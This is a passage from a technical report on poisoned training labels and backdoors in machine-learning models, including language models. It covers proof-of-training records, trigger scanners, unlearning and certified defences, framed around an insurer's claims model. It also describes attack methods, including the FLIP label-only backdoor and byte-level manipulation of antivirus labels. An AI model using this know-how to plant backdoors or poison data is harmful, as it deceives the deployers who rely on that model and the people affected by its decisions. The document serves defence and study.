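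*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that combines such a root with a record of the documents used at each step and fingerprints of the resulting weights. It acknowledges that these checks protect the record but do not verify that the training ran correctly. A supplier could still train on poisoned letters and leave them out of the ledger.

To rule this out, the supplier has to show that the listed data produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls this the proof-of-training-data problem and uses training checkpoints as evidence. A verifier could repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but few could afford to do so for a large model. The paper's protocol costs less, but it still requires the trainer to disclose its data, weights and code, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). It also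 doesn't work when the trainer doesn't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, which excludes many chatbots trained on preference labels.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a faster protocol on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At every training step, their software records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. It then repeats a random sample of steps to check whether the declared data produce the declared update. In their tests, which repeated 1% of steps, the protocol made training of the largest model at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can afterwards ask whether the trainer used a particular example.

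How likely the protocol is to catch a cheating trainer depends on the number of falsified steps. If a repeated step always exposes the falsification, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ such steps is

$$1-0.99^k$$

A supplier that secretly used 20 extra letters, each in a separate step, would have an 18% chance of being caught. If training went over those letters ten times, the chance would rise to 87%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for the amounts of poison that earlier research found effective. Their fast version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines.

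With such a record, the insurer could determine whether the supplier had trained on the falsely labelled letters in a public collection, which membership inference does poorly. The insurer would need to have the letters already, and the record wouldn't show whether their labels were true.

A supplier bound by confidentiality might prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers LoRA-style fine-tuning. In its method, the trainer proves each update separately, merges the proofs into one, and ties a list of data sources to the committed dataset. The main obstacle is computation time. Liu and Sharma cite a zero-knowledge system that needs up to a second per training step for a network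 with 10 million weights, and consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't verify the trace, because the supplier could train exactly as declared and then leave one rater's letters out of the influence calculation. To prevent this, an independent auditor could run the trace, read the flagged letters and tell the insurer only the conclusion. Computing power needn't be the obstacle, since Shan and colleagues searched 2.6 million images in under four hours on one machine. Trainers may still be unwilling. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would verify encrypted checkpoints from developers. It acknowledges that developers may hesitate for commercial reasons, because the trust would have to decrypt the weights to check them.

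The UTrace system of Rose and colleagues uses cryptography instead of an auditor. The data owners split their data into encoded shares and send them to several servers, none of which can read the data alone. The servers jointly train the model and run the trace on the shares. The trace scores each training example by how closely the direction of its gradient matches that of the target case. It then averages each owner's highest scores and releases a ranking of owners, but no scores for individual examples.

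In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten owners, when one owner had planted a BadNet backdoor, UTrace identified that owner 99.8% of the time, with almost no false accusations. For false labels without a trigger, it identified 72% of the malicious owners when there was one and 24% when there were four. Preparing the gradients took 374 hours when the servers were trusted to follow the protocol and 1,372 hours (about eight weeks) when they were not. Each trace then took less than four minutes on a fast local network. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 small images, so tracing a large language model would be a much larger task.

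### What the law gives the insurer

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. The summary covers the types of data and the main sources, not individual examples or labels. The insurer might learn something from it about the language model underneath the supplier's product, but the product itself only sorts letters, so it wouldn't count as general-purpose.

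The Act's duties for high-risk systems address labels more directly. Providers must manage the origin and labelling of their data, document their labelling procedures, make the data as free of errors as possible, and take appropriate measures against data poisoning. Market surveillance authorities can demand full access to the training data, which would include individual labels. The insurer can complain to an authority but has no right to see the data.

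These duties may not cover the claims model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not sorting car repair claims. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators have since worked on a delay, and Nautiyal gives the deadline as December 2027.

Nautiyal also presents Traceprop's records as a way to comply with Article 26 of the Act, which requires companies that deploy high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate in use. These logs would help an insurer document the target case, but they contain no training labels.

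California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including the types of labels they contain. A supplier could comply by stating that its labels are "urgent" and "routine", which the insurer already knows.

A court order is more likely to get individual labels disclosed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers people's injuries and damaged property but not companies' business losses, so it might help an injured driver but probably not the insurer.

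The insurer's best legal route is probably its contract with the supplier. If the contract requires the supplier to keep the training labels and run a trace on request, the insurer doesn't need to show that the system is high-risk or that anyone was injured.

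## Testing and repairing a model without its training data

If the supplier refuses to run the trace or has gone out of business, the insurer can still test the model itself. Without the training data, it can at most learn whether the model has a hidden behaviour and which trigger or topic sets it off, but it can't identify the labels that caused it. In the five-record example, four different missing records would have produced the same weight, so no test of that weight could have identified the false label. A language model sometimes repeats parts of its poisoned training text, but the insurer couldn't confirm that the text was a real training example or learn who had labelled it.

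Three papers from 2026 test models without their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that reconstructs triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) releases about 800 language models with planted backdoors and tries to recover the triggers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) deals with poison that affects a whole task and has no trigger.

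| Test | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase; 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | The weights, and knowledge of the behaviour to look for | Planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | No overall rate; many other tokens also scored high |
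| Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues | Word probabilities from the model and from its version before fine-tuning | Correct task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models | 1 of 30 clean models |

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model's output

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It works in four steps:

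1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each string in front of a few simple questions and score its effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the model's normal answer less likely. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the question, which shows up in its attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others).
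4. Take the ten best strings and compare the model's responses with and without each one. A large difference counts as a backdoor.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time. When the scanner failed, either the second step had not isolated the trigger or the third step had not ranked it in the top ten.

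Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. But their last step measured the similarity between responses for the fixed-phrase attack and counted security flaws for the insecure-code attack. A model that recommends one repair firm might need yet another measure. With only 13 clean models tested, the absence of false alarms is also limited evidence that the false alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be no false alarms about one time in 18.

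Later tests suggest that the scanner works for a fairly narrow class of backdoors. Sun and colleagues ran it on four models with explicit triggers, and it caught two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, although this test used a single sampling setting. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

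The insurer could use the scanner only if it had the model's files and the model could generate text. If the claims model can output only "urgent" or "routine", there is no text in which a trigger could appear. Older methods that search for a trigger by optimisation may suit such a model better, since Bullwinkel and colleagues say they can be effective when there are few possible outputs.

### Trying possible triggers one by one

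Hughes and colleagues assume that the investigator has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model, but knows which behaviour to worry about, such as obeying harmful requests or writing negatively about a subject. The models in the collection have 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 150 prompts, generating about 3.6 million responses per model, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, texts that get a model to break its rules without any backdoor.

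However, the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the attacker had inserted the trigger. The results therefore show how clearly a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. Finding an unknown phrase is much harder, because 24,000 tokens can form about 14 trillion three-token sequences.

Many other tokens can have the same effect as the trigger. In one 4-billion-weight model that had learned to call harmful prompts safe, 97% of the random tokens produced that answer too. To separate triggers from such tokens, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the weights' control over a behaviour. If $B(\theta,x)$ is the strength of the behaviour inside the model, with weights $\theta$ and input $x$, they compute

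$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x\text{ with }c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

For refusals, $B$ measures how strongly the model's internal state points toward refusing. A trigger seems to make the computation bypass the usual refusal mechanism, so $\sigma_1$ drops. Keeping only candidates with a ratio $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most false hits and nearly none of the planted triggers.

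Planting a backdoor also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points, but hardly changed scores on three other benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores. But they measured the changes against a matched clean model, which they assume the investigator doesn't have.

The collection includes one attack without an inserted trigger, in which the model writes negatively about a named person whenever that person comes up. A search through random tokens is unlikely to reveal this unless the investigator already suspects the person, but the insurer can list the names that matter. It could take 50 urgent letters that mention no repair firm, add the names of 200 local firms in turn, and see which names change the answer to "routine". This takes 10,000 queries and no access to the weights. Similar names are also worth checking, because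 in one model with a backdoor tied to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time.

### False labels without a trigger

If the attacker had instead falsified labels on brake letters regardless of which firm did the repair, the insurer would have no firm name to delete and no sharp change to look for. It would have to notice that the model misjudges brake letters more often than other urgent letters, and then rule out that brake letters are simply harder to judge.

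Small shifts also take many more letters to detect than large ones. If the model misclassifies 5% of other urgent letters and 10% of brake letters, the insurer would need about 430 correctly labelled letters of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. When a name flips nearly every answer, testing ten letters with and without the name is enough.

Sun and colleagues study a version of this problem in models that follow written instructions. Their attacker makes certain content appear whenever the model performs one task, for example by getting "Guatemala" into its verses. The investigator compares the fine-tuned model with its base model, meaning the same model before fine-tuning, on 141 candidate tasks. For each next word, the difference between the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the two models assign is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

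$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero if the two models agree. If one model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the result is about 0.10. Each task's score is the average over many words and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to a second stage.

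Fine-tuning on clean data changes these probabilities too, so the second stage collects 90 responses per task from each model and searches them for phrases of up to six words. It reports poisoning if a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and none of the base model's.

Detection depends heavily on how well the attack worked. For the Llama models, the method identified the correct task in 45 of the 53 cases where the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of responses, but in only 11 of the other 55. Its one false alarm among the 30 clean models came from the phrase "make sure", which the model had learned from unpoisoned training data. An attacker can hide by rotating several names for the same thing, as one attack did with five aliases. The investigator also has to guess the right tasks in advance. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from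 the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models of this kind, and it flagged none of them. The text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the attacker's content, but no string acted as a trigger, so the models scored no higher than clean ones.

Localize-and-Detect would suit the insurer's chatbot better than the claims model, because a chatbot writes text in which a firm's name can recur. To use it, the insurer would need the chatbot's base model, which the provider may not offer.

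### When another model makes a useful comparison

A comparison model helps show which behaviors are normal for a task. The second stage of Localize-and-Detect raised no alarms in 430 checks on clean models when it used the base model's responses, but would have raised an alarm in 96 of those checks without them.

The same comparison can also miss poison. The method missed two attacks that made verses mention "Birds", because the base model already used that word in verses. If the poison came from the base model's own training data, both models might recommend the same repair firm, and the comparison would show no difference. A model from a different developer would be a more useful comparison, if it has a different base model and its labels come from a different source.

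Sun and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity with that of clean models fine-tuned on the same task. This comparison ranked the poisoned task in the top three for all 108 models, while their ordinary method did so for 73. But in three pairs of models trained on the same task, with one poisoned and one clean model in each pair, the better of the comparison's signals ranked that task first for both models. The high rank therefore showed which task the models were trained on, which isn't evidence of poisoning.

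The insurer's simplest comparison is to run another supplier's claims model on the same letters and read those the two models classify differently. If most of them mention one firm, the insurer has a good reason to investigate. If they are spread evenly across firms, the two suppliers may just have different criteria for separating urgent letters from routine ones.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a hypothetical set of 1,000 models includes 10 poisoned ones, and a test catches 80% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The test would catch 8 poisoned models, miss 2, and flag about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 14% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

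Running a second, independent test with the same error rates on the flagged models would leave about 6 poisoned and 2 or 3 clean ones still flagged. But the two tests may well make mistakes on the same models, in which case the second would help less.

A company that scans every model it downloads is in roughly this position, and should treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. The insurer starts with a model that already misbehaves. If the insurer puts the chance of poisoning at 50% before running the same test, a positive result raises it to 94%.

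### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

The insurer may want to repair the model even if it can't identify every trigger, but ordinary further training may not be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

Deleting parts of the network needs no training data, but the results are mixed. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers. In models with a backdoor for obeying harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative were harder to remove. Deleting 90% of the network raised their success rate from 46% to between 61% and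 81%, even though the model's knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., June 2026) reported a more promising approach. The researchers studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words that made the model switch to French or German, write positively or negatively, use only capitals or only lowercase letters, or repeat a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text with the trigger inserted in 1% of the samples. They left the text after the trigger unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

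Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. Removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence ones almost intact. Training on the same sort of web text without any triggers removed no backdoors, so the extra training alone didn't cause the removals.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant its own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoors as well. The best evidence comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. Bouger and colleagues later added a small-letters backdoor, and removing it weakened the two older ones.

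All the triggers had the same form, though, as the researchers acknowledge. The models may have learned to ignore strings of odd words, which would do little against a backdoor triggered by the ordinary name of a repair firm. The researchers also found that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways. A defender can't use this to predict success against an unknown backdoor, because comparing the changes requires having already removed that backdoor once.

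### Repair when only some of the poison is known

A trainer, or a deployer that received the training data, may find a few false labels and suspect there are more. An influence ranking can supply a set of examples to unlearn, as with Δ-Influence, but the set may be incomplete. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of incomplete sets in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* by poisoning 500 CIFAR-10 images with the BadNet patch attack. Retraining without the identified images did not help until they had identified more than 80% of the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned images left among 50,000, the backdoor was as strong as before.

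SSD, which weakens selected weights, removed the backdoor when researchers had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method and reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% in its tests.

The results reversed for false labels without a trigger. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog images. SSD had no effect on the resulting confusion, while retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the false labels. The model's response to a patch seems to depend on a few weights that SSD can find and weaken. The confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many weights, with no small group for SSD to target.

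Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences by how much the false examples have in common. A network can relearn a shared pattern, such as a patch, from the few poisoned examples left in the data. Random labelling mistakes mostly affect the network's answers on the mislabelled examples. Their method adds new neurons, steers the effect of the remaining poison into them during further training, and then switches them off. Of the methods they tested, only this one did well on triggers, swapped classes and random mistakes, with between 10% and 100% of the poison identified. They tested it on image classifiers, and it needs the training data.

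Finding all the poisoned data doesn't guarantee a full repair either. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on networks trained on thousands of known false labels or backdoor images, and their results varied considerably with the type of attack.

A trainer may also have deleted the poisoned examples before repairing the model. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, show how to proceed if it kept the other examples and one saved gradient, computed over all the data at the end of training. Gradients add up, so

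$$\nabla L(\text{deleted})=\nabla L(\text{all})-\nabla L(\text{remaining})$$

The method takes one step that raises the loss on the deleted data, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and fine-tunes on the rest. In the five-record example, the false record's gradient is +3.14, so a single step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight from 0.286 to 0.6, exactly the weight that refitting without the false record gives. A large network is more complicated, so it also needs the resetting and fine-tuning.

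The insurer has neither the saved gradient nor the supplier's remaining letters. Newatia and colleagues point out that nobody can fully remove the influence of data without some information about it. But the insurer does know how the model misbehaves, and it can use that to choose a repair.

### Fine-tune, restrict or replace

Fine-tuning requires the weights or a service that lets customers train the model. The insurer could insert the repair firm's name into a few hundred of its own letters and train the model on them with the correct labels. It should include routine letters as well as urgent ones, or the model may learn that the name always means "urgent". Training on letters without the name would probably do little, since web text without triggers did little in Bouger and colleagues' experiments.

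To check the result, the insurer needs urgent letters that were not used in the training and that give the firm's name in full, abbreviated and misspelled. If the model gets all of 300 such letters right, its true error rate on letters like these is probably below 1%. The insurer should also compare accuracy on ordinary letters before and after the repair, though neither test would reveal a second trigger.

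Restricting use requires only query access, and the insurer could start the same day. It already knows that deleting the firm's name from the brake letter corrects the answer, so it could replace every company name with "the garage" before a letter reaches the model. It could also send all letters about brakes or injuries to a person. To test the replacement, the insurer can run the same letters with and without the names and have staff read any for which the model's answer changes. Staff should also keep reading some of the letters marked "routine". If the firm appears in one letter in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including it, so the insurer should include some letters that mention each firm.

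Replacing the model takes longest, but it is the only option that could remove triggers nobody has found. It works only if the new model has a separate origin. Another supplier may have fine-tuned the same base model or bought labels from the same service, so the insurer should ask about both before signing. It can then run the old and new models side by side for a month, with company names left in, and have staff judge the letters on which the models disagree. The insurer should also run the test with 200 firm names on the new model, since it could have its own backdoor.

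## Checking labels before training and limiting each source

A trainer that gets its labels from raters, users or an outside service can check them before training a model on them. It can also limit how much each source contributes, which may help even if the check misses the false labels.

### A backdoor made only of labels

In the attack by Gu and colleagues, some training images contained the trigger, so a person looking through them might have noticed it. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without touching any image. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

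1. The attacker trains a network on images with the trigger and the wanted label, and saves checkpoints.
2. Starting from one of these checkpoints, the attacker compares a training step on the triggered images with a step on the original images. They adjust the labels of the original images until both steps change the weights in nearly the same way, and repeat this for other checkpoints.
3. The adjusted labels are mixtures of classes. The attacker finds the images for which a wrong class beats the right one by the most, and gives them that wrong class as their label.

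The second step minimises

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{trigger}}-\theta_{\text{labels}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{trigger}}-\theta_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\theta_k$ are the checkpoint's weights, $\theta_{\text{trigger}}$ the weights after a step on the triggered images, and $\theta_{\text{labels}}$ the weights after a step on the original images with adjusted labels. If this were zero at every step, the labels alone would reproduce the backdoored network.

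The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 when the attacker wants trucks with the trigger classified as deer.

| Trigger | 150 false labels | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Small patch in each corner | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

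In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the wave-pattern attack with 1,500 false labels, or 3% of the dataset. Their network classified 99.7% of the truck images containing the pattern as deer, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

Relabelling random trucks as deer takes about ten times as many false labels as choosing the labels carefully, according to Jha and colleagues. The attacker also has to know some of the training images in advance, and the attack weakens as the share they know falls. Colluding raters might know enough of them, but a single rater who sees 2% of the data probably wouldn't.

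A model that labels training data can pass on a backdoor in a similar way. Jha and colleagues transferred a backdoor through labels optimised with a version of FLIP. When they used an ordinary backdoored network to label clean images, the network trained on those labels had an attack success rate of only 0.2%.

### Comparing each label with similar examples

One way to find false labels is to compare each example with others like it. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) automatically gave each training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They tested this on simple classifiers trained on 100 examples. False labels on 20% of the examples multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 6, and relabelling brought it back to about the level for clean data. They needed a small trusted dataset to choose the number of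 neighbours, and the method slightly increased the error when there was no attack.

An example's neighbours depend on how the trainer measures similarity. Several defences compare examples by their features, the numbers the trained network computes just before its final answer. But if the network has learned the false labels, it may compute similar features for real cats and for a dog mislabelled as a cat.

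Dey and Islam measured how much this matters by running the same test on different sets of features. For each image, the test finds the 20 most similar images and computes the share that have a different label. They report the test's AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Features used for the neighbour test, dog-to-cat attack | AUROC |
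|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network design, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, was frozen, meaning its weights didn't change during the experiment. The last row is a control that a real defender couldn't use, because it requires correct labels, and anyone who has those doesn't need the test. It shows that the classifier's features were poor because it had fit the false labels, not because classifiers generally have poor features for this purpose.

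A second test, the prototype audit, compares each image with the average of each class. If $f$ is the image's feature list, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $y$ the label in the dataset, the suspicion score is

$$\max_c\, f\cdot\mu_c-f\cdot\mu_y$$

Suppose a claims letter has a similarity of 0.8 to the average urgent letter and 0.5 to the average routine one. Its score is 0.3 if it is labeled "routine" and zero if it is labeled "urgent". False labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam recomputed each average after dropping the fifth of the class furthest from it.

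### What the audit removed and what it missed

Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the network. They compared the prototype audit with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned network's features for unusual examples. Jha and colleagues had recommended SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
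|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype audit had to delete only 69 correctly labelled images to find 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, while SPECTRE had to delete 8,555. In the dog attack, the prototype audit had to delete 2,082, and SPECTRE didn't reach 90% even after deleting half of every class. But a real trainer can't stop at exactly 90%, because it doesn't know which labels are false. The attacker had falsified only 1,500 labels, so the 2,981 images deleted before retraining must have included at least 1,481 correctly labelled ones, though losing them did little visible harm to accuracy.

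About six points of the remaining 24.3% are ordinary mistakes, because a network trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. The rest probably remain because the encoder represents some dogs much like cats. Dey and Islam counted how many images an attacker could relabel so that the new label still matched those of at least half of the image's neighbours. There were 265 such dogs and no such trucks. The counts for two other pairs of classes were 72 and 82, and the attack success rate after the audit was about 24% for those pairs too. Only one pair with a count of zero was tested, so it's unclear how reliable this pattern is. But urgent and routine letters seem likely to overlap as dogs and cats do, so the audit would probably work only partly for a supplier.

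A better detection score didn't always mean a safer model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time with Confident Learning, against about 25% with the prototype audit. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the trainer deletes only the images at the top, where Confident Learning had placed far fewer of the false labels. As with influence rankings, the trainer has to retrain and test the model to learn whether the deletion worked.

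An attacker who knows which audit the trainer uses can evade it. Dey and Islam let the attacker use only false labels that would look ordinary to the prototype audit. The audit then caught 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour test caught 58.5%. But combining or switching tests may not help much. In another experiment with such an attacker, switching to the neighbour test raised the share caught from 28.4% to 45.0%, but attack success fell by only about two points, which could be chance. Evading the audit also weakens the attack. When restricted to ordinary-looking labels, it succeeded less than 30% of the time even before any images were deleted.

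The audit is quick, since running the encoder once over the dataset took about 8% as long as training the network. The main risk is that it may not work on unfamiliar data. DINOv2 sorts CIFAR-10 images into the right classes 96.3% of the time without any training on them, but a text encoder may be much worse at telling urgent claims letters from others. The supplier could test this by having trusted staff label a few hundred letters and checking how often a letter's neighbours have the same label.

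### What this suggests for influence scores

Influence scores also come from a model that was fitted to the suspect labels, so they may have the same weakness. This is an inference, because Dey and Islam didn't test influence functions. Their closest test ranked images by the poisoned network's own loss. Finding 90% of the false labels this way would have meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. Self-influence depends heavily on gradient size, and gradients shrink along with the loss, so it would probably do badly here too.

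Scores computed from a target case might do better, because they also depend on gradient direction. FLIP chooses labels whose gradients resemble those of triggered images, so tracing from a triggered image might find them, especially at an early checkpoint.

The poisoned model has learned a response to the trigger, which a frozen encoder lacks. Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups within a class, benefits from this response. In the dog attack, its AUROC within the target class was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on the frozen encoder's. A trainer therefore has reason to check labels with a frozen encoder before training and to reserve influence scores for tracing a specific complaint afterwards.

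### A label source that the trainer cannot inspect

Some labels come from services whose rules the trainer can't see, such as the antivirus engines that label files for malware detectors. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues showed how an outsider can falsify these labels just by submitting files.

The attack works because an antivirus engine may check for a few specific bytes, whereas a learned detector weighs features of the whole file. Changing those bytes can reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. To find them, the attacker overwrites part of a file, submits it and checks whether the verdict changes, then halves the search area and repeats. This took about 19 queries per byte, as expected for files of up to a megabyte.

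The attacker overwrites these bytes in malware to get the label "benign", or inserts malware-like bytes into a harmless program to get the label "malicious". They then submit many slightly different copies and wait for trainers to collect them.

Yang and colleagues trained eight detectors on the combined verdicts of 13 engines. With 100 copies of each target file, or 0.06% of the training data per target, the detectors misclassified 92% of the 60 original files on average. With five copies per target, they misclassified 56%. The detectors' average score on clean files hardly changed.

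These experiments assumed that the trainer would collect the attacker's files. The researchers also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a public service that combines more than 70 antivirus engines. Trainers commonly treat about ten detections as proof of malware. On average, 26 engines flagged the altered harmless programs, up from zero before the changes. For altered malware, the average fell from 52 engines to 29, which is still too many for the files to be labeled "benign".

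None of six defences reduced the average attack success rate below 82%. The neighbour test wasn't among them, but it could easily fail too. If the attacker submits 100 near-identical files with the same false label, all 20 of a file's nearest neighbours may be copies that share its label. The trainer should therefore group near-copies before running the test.

Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of near-copies in the training data or giving them less weight. They also advise trainers to keep public submissions separate from trusted files and to look more closely at files that the engines disagree on or whose labels changed suddenly.

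### Guarantees that do not require finding the poison

Certified defences limit the effect of false labels without identifying them. They prove that a particular prediction would stay the same if someone changed up to a certain number of training labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, add random errors to the labels on purpose. Imagine training many classifiers, each time flipping every label with probability $q$, and then taking the majority answer. An attacker's few changes make little difference among so many random ones. With two classes, if a share $p$ of the classifiers give the majority answer, that answer is safe against $r$ changed labels as long as

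$$r\le\frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

When 99% of the classifiers agree, the guarantee covers 19 changed labels if $q$ is 0.4 and none if $q$ is 0.1. But a higher $q$ adds more random errors to the labels, which makes the classifiers less likely to agree.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using a linear one, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a bound on $p$ directly. On CIFAR-10, their method classified half of the test images correctly with a guarantee against 175 changed labels. However, the features have to come from a network that wasn't trained on the suspect labels, and accuracy can fall. The method was 94.5% accurate at telling handwritten ones from sevens, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

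Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. One false label can affect only one model, and so only one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the guarantee covers

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed labels, provided that a tie goes to the winner. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the trainer subtracts one from the difference before halving it.

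Suppose the supplier divides its 5,000 letters among 50 models, and 36 of them mark the brake letter "urgent" while 14 mark it "routine". The difference is 22 votes, so the guarantee covers 11 false labels. In the worst case, these would change 11 votes and produce a 25–25 tie, which the supplier has decided in advance to count as "urgent". A twelfth could change the answer to "routine". The supplier must assign letters to models by their text alone, because otherwise changing a label could move a letter from one model to another and affect two votes.

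The guarantee also applies to letters that contain a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoned training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

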